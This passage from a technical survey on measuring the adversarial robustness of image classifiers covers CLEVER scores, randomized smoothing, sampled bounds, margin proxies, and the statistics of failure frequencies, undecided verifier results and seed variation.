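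1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the input, calculate the gradient norm of the margin at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, and CLEVER uses that value as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by the estimate. If the result is larger than R, return R.

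The third step uses extreme value theory. As the batches grow, the distribution of their suitably rescaled maxima can approach only one of three types of distribution, if it approaches a non-degenerate one at all. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull, which has a finite upper limit, because gradient norms also have one when a Lipschitz constant exists. The fitted limit can be higher than every sampled value, which is an advantage over taking the largest sample.

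This justification is weaker for a ReLU network, because the gradient is constant within each linear region and its norm takes only finitely many values. In the small network, those values are 0, 2 and 4. With large batches every maximum would be 4, so there would be no curve to fit. Large networks have so many regions that the values can look continuous, and Weng and colleagues found the maxima compatible with a reverse Weibull distribution for at least 93% of images in every test they ran. But these tests only check how well the curve fits the observed maxima, and the score depends on the curve's upper endpoint.

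CLEVER overestimates the safe distance if the samples miss the steep parts of the function. If no sample activated the second unit of the small network, the largest observed norm would be 2 and the score would be the smaller of 2 and R, which exceeds the true ρ for any R above 1.5. With two inputs and R = 2, the second unit is active in 28% of the square, so 20 random points would all miss that region only about 0.14% of the time. With thousands of inputs, a steep region can take up so little of the volume that half a million samples all miss it.

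### How CLEVER compares with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on 11 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with R = 5. They compared each score with the distance to an adversarial example, because a score above that distance can't be a valid lower bound on ρ. The table shows L2 results for 100 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target classes.

| Network | Mean Carlini-Wagner distance | Mean CLEVER score | Images with score above distance |
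|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

These percentages count only the errors that the attack exposed. A score can also exceed ρ but fall below the attack distance, and the comparison would not reveal that error.

On some smaller networks, even the average score was too high. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class as the target, the mean CLEVER score was 0.599, above the mean attack distance of 0.262. When Weng and colleagues took the smallest score over all classes instead, the mean score was below the mean attack distance on all eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, though individual images could still have invalid scores.

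For L-infinity distances on ImageNet, the score never exceeded the attack distance but was much smaller. On ResNet-50 with random targets, for example, the mean score was 0.002 and the better attack's mean distance was 0.012. The true distance could lie anywhere between these values or below both.

CLEVER is also slow. One batch took 2.9 seconds on MobileNet and 8.9 on Inception-v3, so 500 batches take about 24 and 74 minutes per image and target class. Weng and colleagues report that 50 or 100 batches usually give a similar score.

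### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that an estimated bound may not hold. His counterexample adds a staircase function in front of a fragile network to round every pixel to one of 255 levels per unit. This hardly affects the images, but the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is 0. CLEVER therefore returns the highest possible score, as it would for a constant function.

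A staircase function has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and CLEVER's theory doesn't cover it. Goodfellow answered this objection by replacing the jumps with steep ramps, which give the function a Lipschitz constant. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will almost certainly miss them. He added that rounding can make gradients vanish in ordinary networks too, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. CLEVER is therefore vulnerable to gradient masking, as gradient attacks are.

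Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They kept the staircase when running the network forwards but treated it as the identity function when calculating gradients, which is reasonable because the staircase changes its input so little. They also pointed out that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids vanishing gradients from the final conversion to probabilities, and that they intend CLEVER for evaluators who can inspect the network.

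They tested the repair on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two input transformations, JPEG compression and a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour value. For the runner-up class, the mean score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.115 with JPEG and 0.102 with the bit reduction, so the transformations no longer inflated the score.

This resolves the staircase example if the evaluator knows which layer masks the gradients. Goodfellow had already accepted that removing the staircase might give reasonable estimates. His main objection still stands, because the repaired score remains an estimate and can exceed ρ without any indication that it has.

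The reply also introduced a second-order score for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the actual gradient norm b at the input and an estimate a of the largest curvature nearby. For L2 distances, the margin γ can't reach 0 before

ε = ( −b + √(b² + 2aγ) ) / a.

This avoids assuming the steepest slope from the start, but random samples can miss high curvature as well as steep slopes. On a CIFAR-10 network, the new score was on average slightly higher for the runner-up class (0.026 vs. 0.024) and lower for random classes (0.036 vs. 0.049).

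### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, in the form Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019, uses random samples to certify a distance for a new classifier built from the original network. This smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the original network on the copies, and returns the most common label.

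Let p be the probability that the original network gives the winning label A to a noisy copy, and suppose p is above 1/2. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every input within L2 distance

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The formula comes from the worst possible case, in which a flat boundary separates A from the other labels. If A has probability p at the original input, moving a distance t straight towards that boundary lowers it to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ). This stays above 1/2 until t reaches r. No other arrangement of the labels can make A lose votes faster.

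For the small network at (0, 0) with σ = 1, A gets about 96.9% of the votes, so r is about 1.86. In practice p is unknown, and the evaluator has to estimate it:

1. Use a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, to guess the winning label.
2. Draw a fresh set, commonly 100,000 copies, and count the votes for that label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for p and put it into the formula. If the limit is not above 1/2, give no certificate.

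A common choice is to let the confidence limit fail with a probability of at most 0.1% per input. In the small network, 100,000 draws would typically give a certified distance of about 1.84, and 1,000 draws about 1.6. The number of draws also limits how large the certified distance can be. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the confidence limit is only 99.993%, and the certified distance is about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this maximum distance but makes the noisy images harder to classify.

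At 100,000 runs of the network per image, certifying 500 images takes 50 million runs. Many evaluations therefore certify only 500 test images, which adds to the sampling error across inputs. With a failure probability of 0.1% per image, the expected number of false certificates among the 500 is at most 0.5.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. Suppose the input is a single number, and the original classifier returns B between 0.10 and 0.11 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, its ρ is 0.10. With σ = 0.5, noise lands in the B interval less than 1% of the time, so the certified distance is about 1.2. That is correct for the smoothed classifier, which always returns A, but it is twelve times the original classifier's ρ. The small network's certificate of 1.86 is just below the original L2 distance of 1.90, but the method does not guarantee that a certificate will be below the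 original distance.

An evaluator should use the certificate only if the classifier in use is the smoothed one, run on all the noisy copies that each prediction needs. The norm also matters, because an L2 certificate of 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an L-infinity distance of only 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

### Sampled limits inside a relaxation

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which keeps the original network and uses sampling to tighten a linear relaxation. It runs the network on random inputs within the perturbation budget and records each hidden unit's lowest and highest values, instead of computing proven bounds. It then widens each range by a correction from extreme value theory and uses the widened ranges in a standard linear relaxation.

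In the paper's example, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers has a true minimum output of −33.0. The CROWN relaxation gives a lower bound of −42, and sampled limits raise that bound to −34.9.

Marzari and colleagues measured the largest perturbation each method could certify on seven larger networks, using ten random images per network. They state a confidence of at least 99% for PT-LiRPA. The table shows the mean distances for the four ReLU networks.

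| Network | CROWN | Randomized smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0024 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

Across all seven networks, PT-LiRPA's distances were 1.6 to 3.6 times CROWN's. The gain over newer relaxations was smaller, at 1.4 to 1.9 times on three networks. Sampling added less than a second to each network's total running time. The smoothing column isn't directly comparable because its certificates apply to smoothed classifiers.

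The gain over CROWN requires giving up a proof, and the stated confidence is hard to reconcile with the formulas. If each limit fails with probability at most p, the confidence for all m units is 1 − 2mp. With 1,024 units, an overall confidence of 99% needs a p of about 0.000005. But in a separate test on the first network in the table, the bounds became looser than those from the relaxation α-CROWN once p fell below 0.005. If p means the same thing in both places, the method can't achieve both the gains and 99% confidence.

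Random sampling can also fall far short of the true maximum when inputs are high-dimensional. Suppose a unit adds up the changes to all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each between −ε and ε. Its true maximum is 3,072ε, but the sum of random changes has a standard deviation of only 32ε. The largest of 350,000 samples, the number used in these experiments, would be around 150ε, or 5% of the maximum, so the correction would have to supply the other 95%. Interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum for a first-layer unit like this one, but no equally simple check exists for deeper units.

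Marzari and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee that doesn't rely on extreme value theory. With 4,603 random samples, for example, one can be 99% confident that a unit's value is at least as high as the lowest one observed in at least 99.9% of the region. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 0.1%, which may contain an adversarial example.

### How probable is a label change?

Some researchers ask how often a random perturbation changes the label, instead of how close the nearest label change is. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define the probability

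I = Pr [ the label of x + δ differs from the label of x ],

where δ is random, for example uniform over all changes of size at most ε. Average-case robustness is the complement, 1 − I, the share of random changes that leave the label alone.

In the small network with ε = 1.6, the points labelled B form a triangle at the corner (1.6, −1.6) that covers 0.26% of the square, so I is 0.26%. At ε = 1.5, the margin reaches 0 only at one corner, so I is 0 even though ρ is exactly 1.5.

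Simple random sampling works well if label changes are common, but it would need far more than 100 million samples to measure a probability of 10^−8. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

1. Draw a large number of random points, such as 10,000, and calculate the margin at each.
2. Keep the 10% with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the new threshold.
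3. Copy the kept points until there are 10,000 again, then move each by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin above the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches 0, and multiply the shares of points kept in all rounds.

Eight rounds that each keep 10% give an estimate of 0.1^8 = 10^−8. The process would never end if no label change existed, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report 0.

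In a test on 500 questions about a small collision-detection network, all already answered by exact verification, the method found a violation in all 172 cases where one existed and reported 0 for the other 328. Simple sampling with 10 billion points missed eight of the violations. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for simple sampling. The method also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters.

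Any label change that the method finds gives an upper bound on ρ, but an estimate of 0 gives no lower bound, because ρ can be very small even when I is tiny. Consider a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images whose label changes when the changes to an image's 3,072 numbers add up to more than 768ε. Changing every number by ε/4 reaches that boundary, so ρ is ε/4. But random changes between −ε and ε mostly cancel out, and 768ε is 24 standard deviations from the mean of their sum. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, the probability of a label change is below 10^−41.

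An attacker needs only one change that works and can use the gradient to find it. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest adversarial example may matter more against an effective attacker. The probability of a label change is the better measure if real perturbations are random, as with sensor noise, and the random model resembles them. It also distinguishes inputs with the same ρ, since the label may change only in a single narrow region near one input but in most directions around another.

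Averaging I over a test set does not estimate the adversarial frequency φ. If every input were like the one in the linear example, the average would be almost 0 but φ would be 100%.

### The margin as a stand-in for distance

The proxy that takes the least compute is the margin itself, which needs a single run of the network. Margins depend on the scale of the scores, so they can't be used to compare the robustness of two networks, but they may still rank one network's inputs correctly by robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if sorting inputs by margin gives the same order as sorting them by ρ. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some margin threshold separates the inputs with ρ ≤ ε from the rest.

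The small network isn't margin-consistent. At (0, 0) the margin is 4 and ρ is 1.5. At (0.4, −0.5) the margin is higher, 4.1, but ρ is only 1.075, because this point is closer to where the second unit becomes active and the margin starts to fall quickly.

Ngnawé and colleagues measured the relationship on 32 networks trained for robustness, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They used the minimum-norm attack FAB to estimate ρ for all 10,000 test images, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This correlation is the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks. A correlation of 0.74, for example, means the rankings order about 87% of pairs the same way.

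The two exceptions were CIFAR-10 networks by Ding and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.28, and by Xu and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.43. Both were trained with methods that try to increase the distance to the label change directly. This may have altered the usual relationship, but Ngnawé and colleagues don't test that explanation, and a network that Ding and colleagues trained for L2 distances had a correlation of 0.66. A network can also have a low correlation despite high robust accuracy. The network by Xu and colleagues had one of the highest robust accuracies in the study, at 63.9%.

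Even with a fairly high correlation, using the margin to identify fragile images produces many errors. A threshold that catches 95% of the images with an estimated ρ of at most 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the more robust images for the 30 consistent networks. For the two exceptions it flagged about 83%, which makes the margin nearly useless for this purpose on those networks.

For those two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the distance from the output of the last hidden layer, using attack distances for 5,000 training images. The correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of robust images flagged by mistake fell to 51% and 33%, but training the predictor requires thousands of attacks.

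The margin can also reduce the number of attacks needed to estimate robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues attack 500 random test images and choose the margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy of those images. They then estimate robust accuracy on all 10,000 images as the fraction that are correctly classified with a margin above the threshold. They report accurate estimates for the consistent networks and inaccurate ones for the two exceptions.

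The 500 attacked images already give a direct estimate of robust accuracy, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The margins of the other 9,500 images can improve this estimate only if the threshold also works for them, and the threshold depends on which 500 images were drawn. Adversarial examples that the attack misses also make the threshold too low. Checking the correlation on the attacked images first would at least reveal a network like the two exceptions.

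## From per-input results to a figure for the classifier

Margins and sampled slopes can suggest how robust an input is, but guaranteeing a limit on the adversarial frequency requires bounds on ρ. For a fixed budget ε, an attack and a verifier divide the sample into three groups: inputs with a known label change within ε, inputs proven to have none, and undecided inputs.

### A range for the frequency

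Suppose an attack finds adversarial examples within the budget for 210 of 500 inputs, a verifier proves 240 robust, and 50 remain undecided. The sample's true frequency is then between 210/500 = 42%, if all the undecided inputs are robust, and 260/500 = 52%, if none of them is.

The evaluator usually wants the frequency for all inputs from D, so there is also sampling error. If a share p of n independent inputs fails, an approximate 95% interval for the true share is

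p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n ).

We subtract the margin of error from the lower end of the range and add it to the upper end. With 500 inputs, the margin is 4.3 points at the lower end and 4.4 at the upper end, so the range widens from 42%–52% to 37.7%–56.4%.

| Inputs | Broken by attack | Proved robust | Undecided | Range for the sample | Range with 95% sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 210 | 240 | 50 | 42–52% | 38–56% |
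| 5,000 | 2,100 | 2,400 | 500 | 42–52% | 41–53% |

Using ten times as many inputs reduces the sampling error by a factor of about three, but does not reduce the 10-percentage-point gap between the bounds. With an unlimited sample, the result would still be a range of 42–52%.

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports results for an MNIST network at ε = 0.3. A 40-step PGD attack left a robust accuracy of 92.05%, and a verifier with 120 seconds per image proved a robust accuracy of at least 80.68%. The failure rate, including misclassified images, was therefore between 7.95% and 19.32%. The verifier also found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, which raised the lower bound to 18.30% and closed nearly all of the gap.

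### Pairing an attack with an estimated lower bound

In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) looked for both bounds on the same 500 CIFAR-10 images. For the upper bound, they ran PGD in very small steps until the label first changed, then took the smaller of that distance and the distance found by a second attack. For the lower bound, they used CLEVER, which estimates a safe distance but does not guarantee it.

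The experiments used three networks, one trained conventionally, one trained on randomly altered images, and one trained adversarially. The last column of the table covers only images that the network classified correctly.

| Training | Norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Score above attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | L2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Random alterations | L2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
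| Adversarial | L2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
| Conventional | L-infinity | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Random alterations | L-infinity | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

In the last row, even the average score is too high to be a valid lower bound. Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random noise made this network look safe at the random points where CLEVER samples, without making it equally safe in the worst directions. If an evaluator counted every image scoring above ε as proved robust, the upper end of the frequency range could fall below the true frequency.

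The attack distances were more useful. The mean attack distance was about twice as large for the network trained on random alterations as for the conventionally trained one, although their robust accuracies at a budget of 8/255 were almost the same (1.4% and 0%, respectively).

### Why time-outs are not missing at random

Dropping the 50 undecided inputs would give 210/450 = 46.7%, with a 95% interval of about 42–51%. This interval is much narrower than 38–56% only because dropping the undecided inputs amounts to assuming that they fail as often as decided ones.

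Time-outs depend on the input in predictable ways. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a model to predict during a run whether a verifier would finish within 600 seconds. Its features included the relaxation's lower bound, the smallest margin an attack had reached, and the verifier's progress. Among runs that lasted more than ten seconds, it correctly predicted 84% of the time-outs on average and wrongly flagged 5% of the runs that would have finished. Progress was the most useful feature overall, but the bounds and the attack's margin helped early in the run. Both reflect how close the input is to a label change, so whether an input times out is related to its ρ.

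The direction of the resulting bias is hard to know. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks often expose fragile inputs quickly, which leaves robust inputs as the hard cases. They built 225 test cases that are robust by construction, and α,β-CROWN gave the correct answer for 193 within ten minutes each. Counting the other 32 as non-robust would give a frequency of 14%, although the true frequency is 0%.

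The 2018 MNIST network shows the opposite pattern. Images that survived PGD but had no proof of robustness made up 11.37% of the test set, and the verifier found adversarial examples for at least 91% of them. Counting them all as robust would have overstated the share of robust test images by at least 10 percentage points.

Troxell and colleagues point out that VNN-COMP treats a case as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample. That may be a workable rule for scoring verifiers, but in a frequency estimate it would always give the lower end of the range. Reporting both ends is safer.

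Dropping undecided inputs does little harm if there are only a few. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks for small parts of a network that account for its behaviour, excludes time-outs from its robustness statistics. Time-outs made up about 1% of cases for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% for traffic signs and 5% for TaxiNet. Dropping a share u of the inputs changes the frequency by at most u, so the error is at most about one percentage point for MNIST but could approach five for TaxiNet.

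The undecided share can also change with ε. The verifier in *FocusBranch* (2026), which handles changes to a limited number of pixels, verified 99.8% of candidate cases when up to three pixels could change, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five. The three-pixel figure includes two networks that were not in the other tests. A plot of frequency against ε therefore needs a separate range for the frequency at each ε.

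Some results are undecided for reasons unrelated to difficulty. In the tests reported in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, more than half of the inconclusive results came close to the 900-second limit, but almost a third came within the first few seconds because many tools rejected the task. More computing time won't resolve those, so it is useful to record why each input is undecided.

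### More inputs or tighter bounds?

If the frequency is near 50%, the width of the final interval is roughly

u + 1.96/√n,

where u is the undecided share and n the number of inputs. For 500 inputs and u = 10%, this gives 10 + 8.8 = 18.8 points. Quadrupling the sample would save 4.4 points, and halving the undecided share would save 5. With 5,000 inputs, quadrupling the sample would save only 1.4 points, so tighter bounds matter much more.

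Undecided inputs can take most of the computing time. In one test by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN decided 619 of 703 inputs for a CIFAR-10 network in 15.2 hours. If the other 84 all ran to the 600-second limit, they took 14 of those hours, which leaves an average of about 7 seconds for each decided input. Stopping runs that a model predicted would time out cut the total to 4.3 hours without losing any decided inputs.

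Early stopping saved an average of 64% of the running time across all the benchmarks and verifiers tested. This figure doesn't account for the time spent running many inputs to the full time limit to collect training data for the model. The method is therefore most useful for extending an evaluation that has already begun.

A short time limit can achieve much of the same saving. On another CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN decided 193 of 500 inputs in 51.7 hours, but at most 15 of these took longer than ten seconds. A ten-second limit would have cut the total to at most 1.4 hours and raised the undecided share from 61% to at most 64%. With either limit, the range is so wide that adding inputs is almost pointless, and the evaluator needs a better verifier or a different budget. Short limits don't always work. On two fully connected MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN used mixed-integer programming for up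 to the first 240 seconds, so a ten-second limit could have prevented many proofs.

The evaluator can also do long runs on only a random subset of the undecided inputs. Suppose quick methods leave 500 of 5,000 inputs undecided, as in the table above. Long runs on a random 100 of these break 15, prove 65 robust and leave 20 undecided. Because the subset is random, the same shares should hold for all 500, apart from sampling error. The undecided 10% of inputs then divides into 1.5% broken, 6.5% robust and 2% still undecided. This narrows the range for the frequency from 42–52% to 43.5–45.5%, or about 42–47% with sampling error, and takes a fifth of the long runs needed to test all 500.

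### Rare failures

The approximate formula for sampling error works poorly when the frequency is close to 0% or 100%. For 2 failures among 100 inputs, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, while an exact interval, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. With no failures, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. If a sample of 500 inputs contains no failures, 0.6% is a reasonable upper limit for the true frequency, because a frequency of 0.6% would produce such a sample about 5% of the time.

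Finding the weakest inputs takes even larger samples. If an especially fragile kind of input makes up 0.1% of D, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing it. A sample needs about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including one. The smallest distance in a sample is therefore only an upper limit on the smallest distance in the population, even if every ρ is exact.

### What the bounds do to severity

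As the five inputs in the first section showed, overestimating ρ can lower the frequency but never raise it, and can either raise or lower the severity.

Suppose ε = 20 and two inputs have true distances of 5 and 18, so the severity is 11.5. If an attack estimates the distances as 6 and 25, only the 6 counts because 25 exceeds ε, and the severity falls to 6. If the estimates are 6 and 19, both count and the severity rises to 12.5.

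With lower and upper bounds on each distance, we can still find the range of possible severities. Suppose the first distance is between 4 and 6 and the second is between 15 and 25. The severity is lowest, at 4, if the first distance is 4 and the second is above 20. It is highest, at 13, if the distances are 6 and 20. This range is wide for fairly tight bounds because the second input may or may not belong in the average.

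Counting every distance above ε as ε and averaging over all inputs avoids this problem, because raising a distance can then never lower the average. In the example, the lower bounds give (4 + 15)/2 = 9.5 and the upper bounds give (6 + 20)/2 = 13, so the true value of 11.5 must lie between them. This capped mean doesn't replace severity, because it combines how often the classifier fails with how close the failures are, but the direction of its error is known.

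Without a cap, it is also unclear what distance to give inputs that the attack never breaks. When their attacks failed on 4% of images for the adversarially trained network, Siedel and colleagues gave these images the largest distance found for any other image. The true distances may be larger, so that value isn't an upper bound. It affects the plain mean but not the frequency at smaller budgets.

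Severity also has a larger sampling error than the sample size suggests, because it is averaged only over inputs whose label changes within the budget. Bastani and colleagues' linear program found such changes for 7.15% of MNIST images, so a sample of 500 would contain only about 36 such images. If their distances have a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the 95% margin of error for the severity is about 1.7 pixels. Reducing it to 0.5 pixels would take about 384 such images, and therefore a sample of about 5,400. A more robust classifier would need a larger sample, because fewer of its inputs would change label within the budget.

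### Comparing two classifiers on the same inputs

Suppose classifier A fails on 210 of 500 inputs and classifier B on 235, with no undecided inputs. The difference is 5 percentage points. If each classifier had its own random sample, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be 6.2 points, so chance alone could explain it.

If both classifiers use the same inputs, those on which both fail or both succeed cancel out, and only the disagreements matter. With b inputs on which only A fails and c on which only B fails, the standard error of the difference is

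√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

If A alone fails on 20 inputs and B alone on 45, the margin of error is 3.1 points and the interval for the difference runs from 1.9 to 8.1 points, so the evidence now favours A.

Pairing helps more when the two classifiers tend to fail on the same inputs. If A alone fails on 65 inputs and B alone fails on 90, the difference is still 5 points, but the margin of error is 4.9. Bosman and colleagues found only a modest correlation between networks' robustness rankings on test images, so pairing may sometimes help little.

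Undecided inputs can easily outweigh this gain. If each classifier has 50 undecided inputs in addition to its known failures, A fails on 210 to 260 inputs and B on 235 to 285. B's frequency could be anywhere from 5 points lower than A's to 15 points higher, even before sampling error. A larger sample won't show which classifier is more robust if the undecided shares stay the same.

### Choosing a failure rate instead of a budget

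Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, reverse the usual question. Instead of choosing ε and measuring how many inputs fail, they choose an acceptable failure rate σ, such as 5%, and find the largest ε that keeps failures within it. This robustness margin is the σ-quantile of the critical ε values. (It is a distance, unlike the margin between two class scores.)

Choosing σ may be easier for someone who knows what error rate is acceptable for an application but has no intuition for pixel distances. Someone still has to choose it, though, and Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that a different σ can change which network looks more robust. They leave out misclassified inputs. If those counted as distance 0, any network with an error rate above 5% would have a robustness margin of 0 at σ = 5%.

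Raising any input's distance can't lower a quantile, so the quantiles of the lower and upper bounds enclose the sample's true quantile. A few inputs that no attack can break don't matter for the 5% quantile, because it depends on the most fragile inputs.

To allow for sampling error, Kielhöfer and colleagues sort the distances and use the binomial distribution to choose two of them as the ends of an interval. For σ = 5% and 100 inputs, the 95% interval runs from the second-smallest distance to the eleventh-smallest. With 20 inputs, their formula gives the smallest and the fourth-smallest, which contain the true quantile between them only about 63% of the time. A sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including no input from the most fragile 5%, and then even its smallest distance is above the true quantile. This helps explain why, in their experiments with fewer than 20 inputs, the method often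 wrongly rated one of two equally robust networks as more robust.

Their other method assumes that the distances follow a log-normal distribution and calculates the interval from the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms. In tests on three MNIST networks, it needed about 100 inputs to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, compared with at least 200 for the method based on sorting. These numbers come from only two pairs of networks that really differed in robustness, and a smaller difference would require more inputs. The reduction also depends on how well the log-normal distribution fits the smallest distances, where the evidence for it is weak.

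### Variation between training runs

Everything so far concerns one trained network. A claim about a training method must also account for randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. A number called the seed controls these random choices, so training again with a different seed produces a different network.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness varies with the training seed. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each at a test accuracy of about 99.4%. They trained ten more to recognise frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, with a target accuracy of 84%. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image, and counted the images on which it proved each network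 robust.

They also counted the proofs separately for the first 50 images and the last 50. A high correlation between the two counts means networks with many proofs in one half also have many in the other. The table shows all three MNIST budgets and three of the six Mars budgets.

| Dataset | ε | Mean share proved | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
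| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

The paper is inconsistent about the correlations. Its discussion of earlier work gives 96.3% for MNIST and 45.5% for Mars. The MNIST figure is not in the results table, and the Mars figure is the one for ε = 0.0007. Elsewhere the paper gives minimum correlations of 96.6% and 31.1%, which match the table and are probably correct.

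The MNIST networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so accuracy was almost no help in predicting these differences. Sampling error also explains little of them. For a network with 54% of images proved, a sample of 100 images gives a standard deviation of about 5 points. Squaring that gives a variance that is at most 3% of the variance between the MNIST networks.

On the Mars images at ε = 0.0006, sampling error alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points, close to the 5.9 that Le and Cao observed. Fifty images per half are too few to rank networks that differ so little, so a low correlation between the halves is unsurprising. With a standard correction for test length, the estimated correlation between two full sets of 100 images is about 0.47. This estimate is very uncertain because, with only ten networks, the 95% interval for the original correlation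 of 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

Le and Cao conclude that a "lucky" seed may not stay lucky on new images. The warning is fair for a test of 100 images, but a larger test set should make the Mars ranking more reliable. A larger set would not reduce the MNIST spread, which comes from the networks themselves.

The MNIST spread is less extreme when measured as distance. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share of images proved robust falls by about 30 points for every 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of very roughly 0.001 in typical distance, or 14% of ε. The networks look different partly because many images have distances close to the chosen budget. Some of the spread may also come from how easy each network is to verify, because time-outs count as failures.

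Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. They argue that these improvements are unconvincing because the spread between seeds is larger. But they trained their networks with an ordinary loss, and the methods in the 11 papers, which are meant to improve certified robustness, may produce less variation between seeds. Their experiment is a good reason to measure that variation, but it doesn't show that the published improvements are due to chance.

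The spread between seeds doesn't add to the uncertainty about a particular network being deployed, provided the test images weren't used to choose it, but it can be the main source of error when comparing training methods. With a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the average over ten seeds has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points. Testing each network on more images would hardly reduce this margin, so the extra computing time would be better used to train and test more networks.
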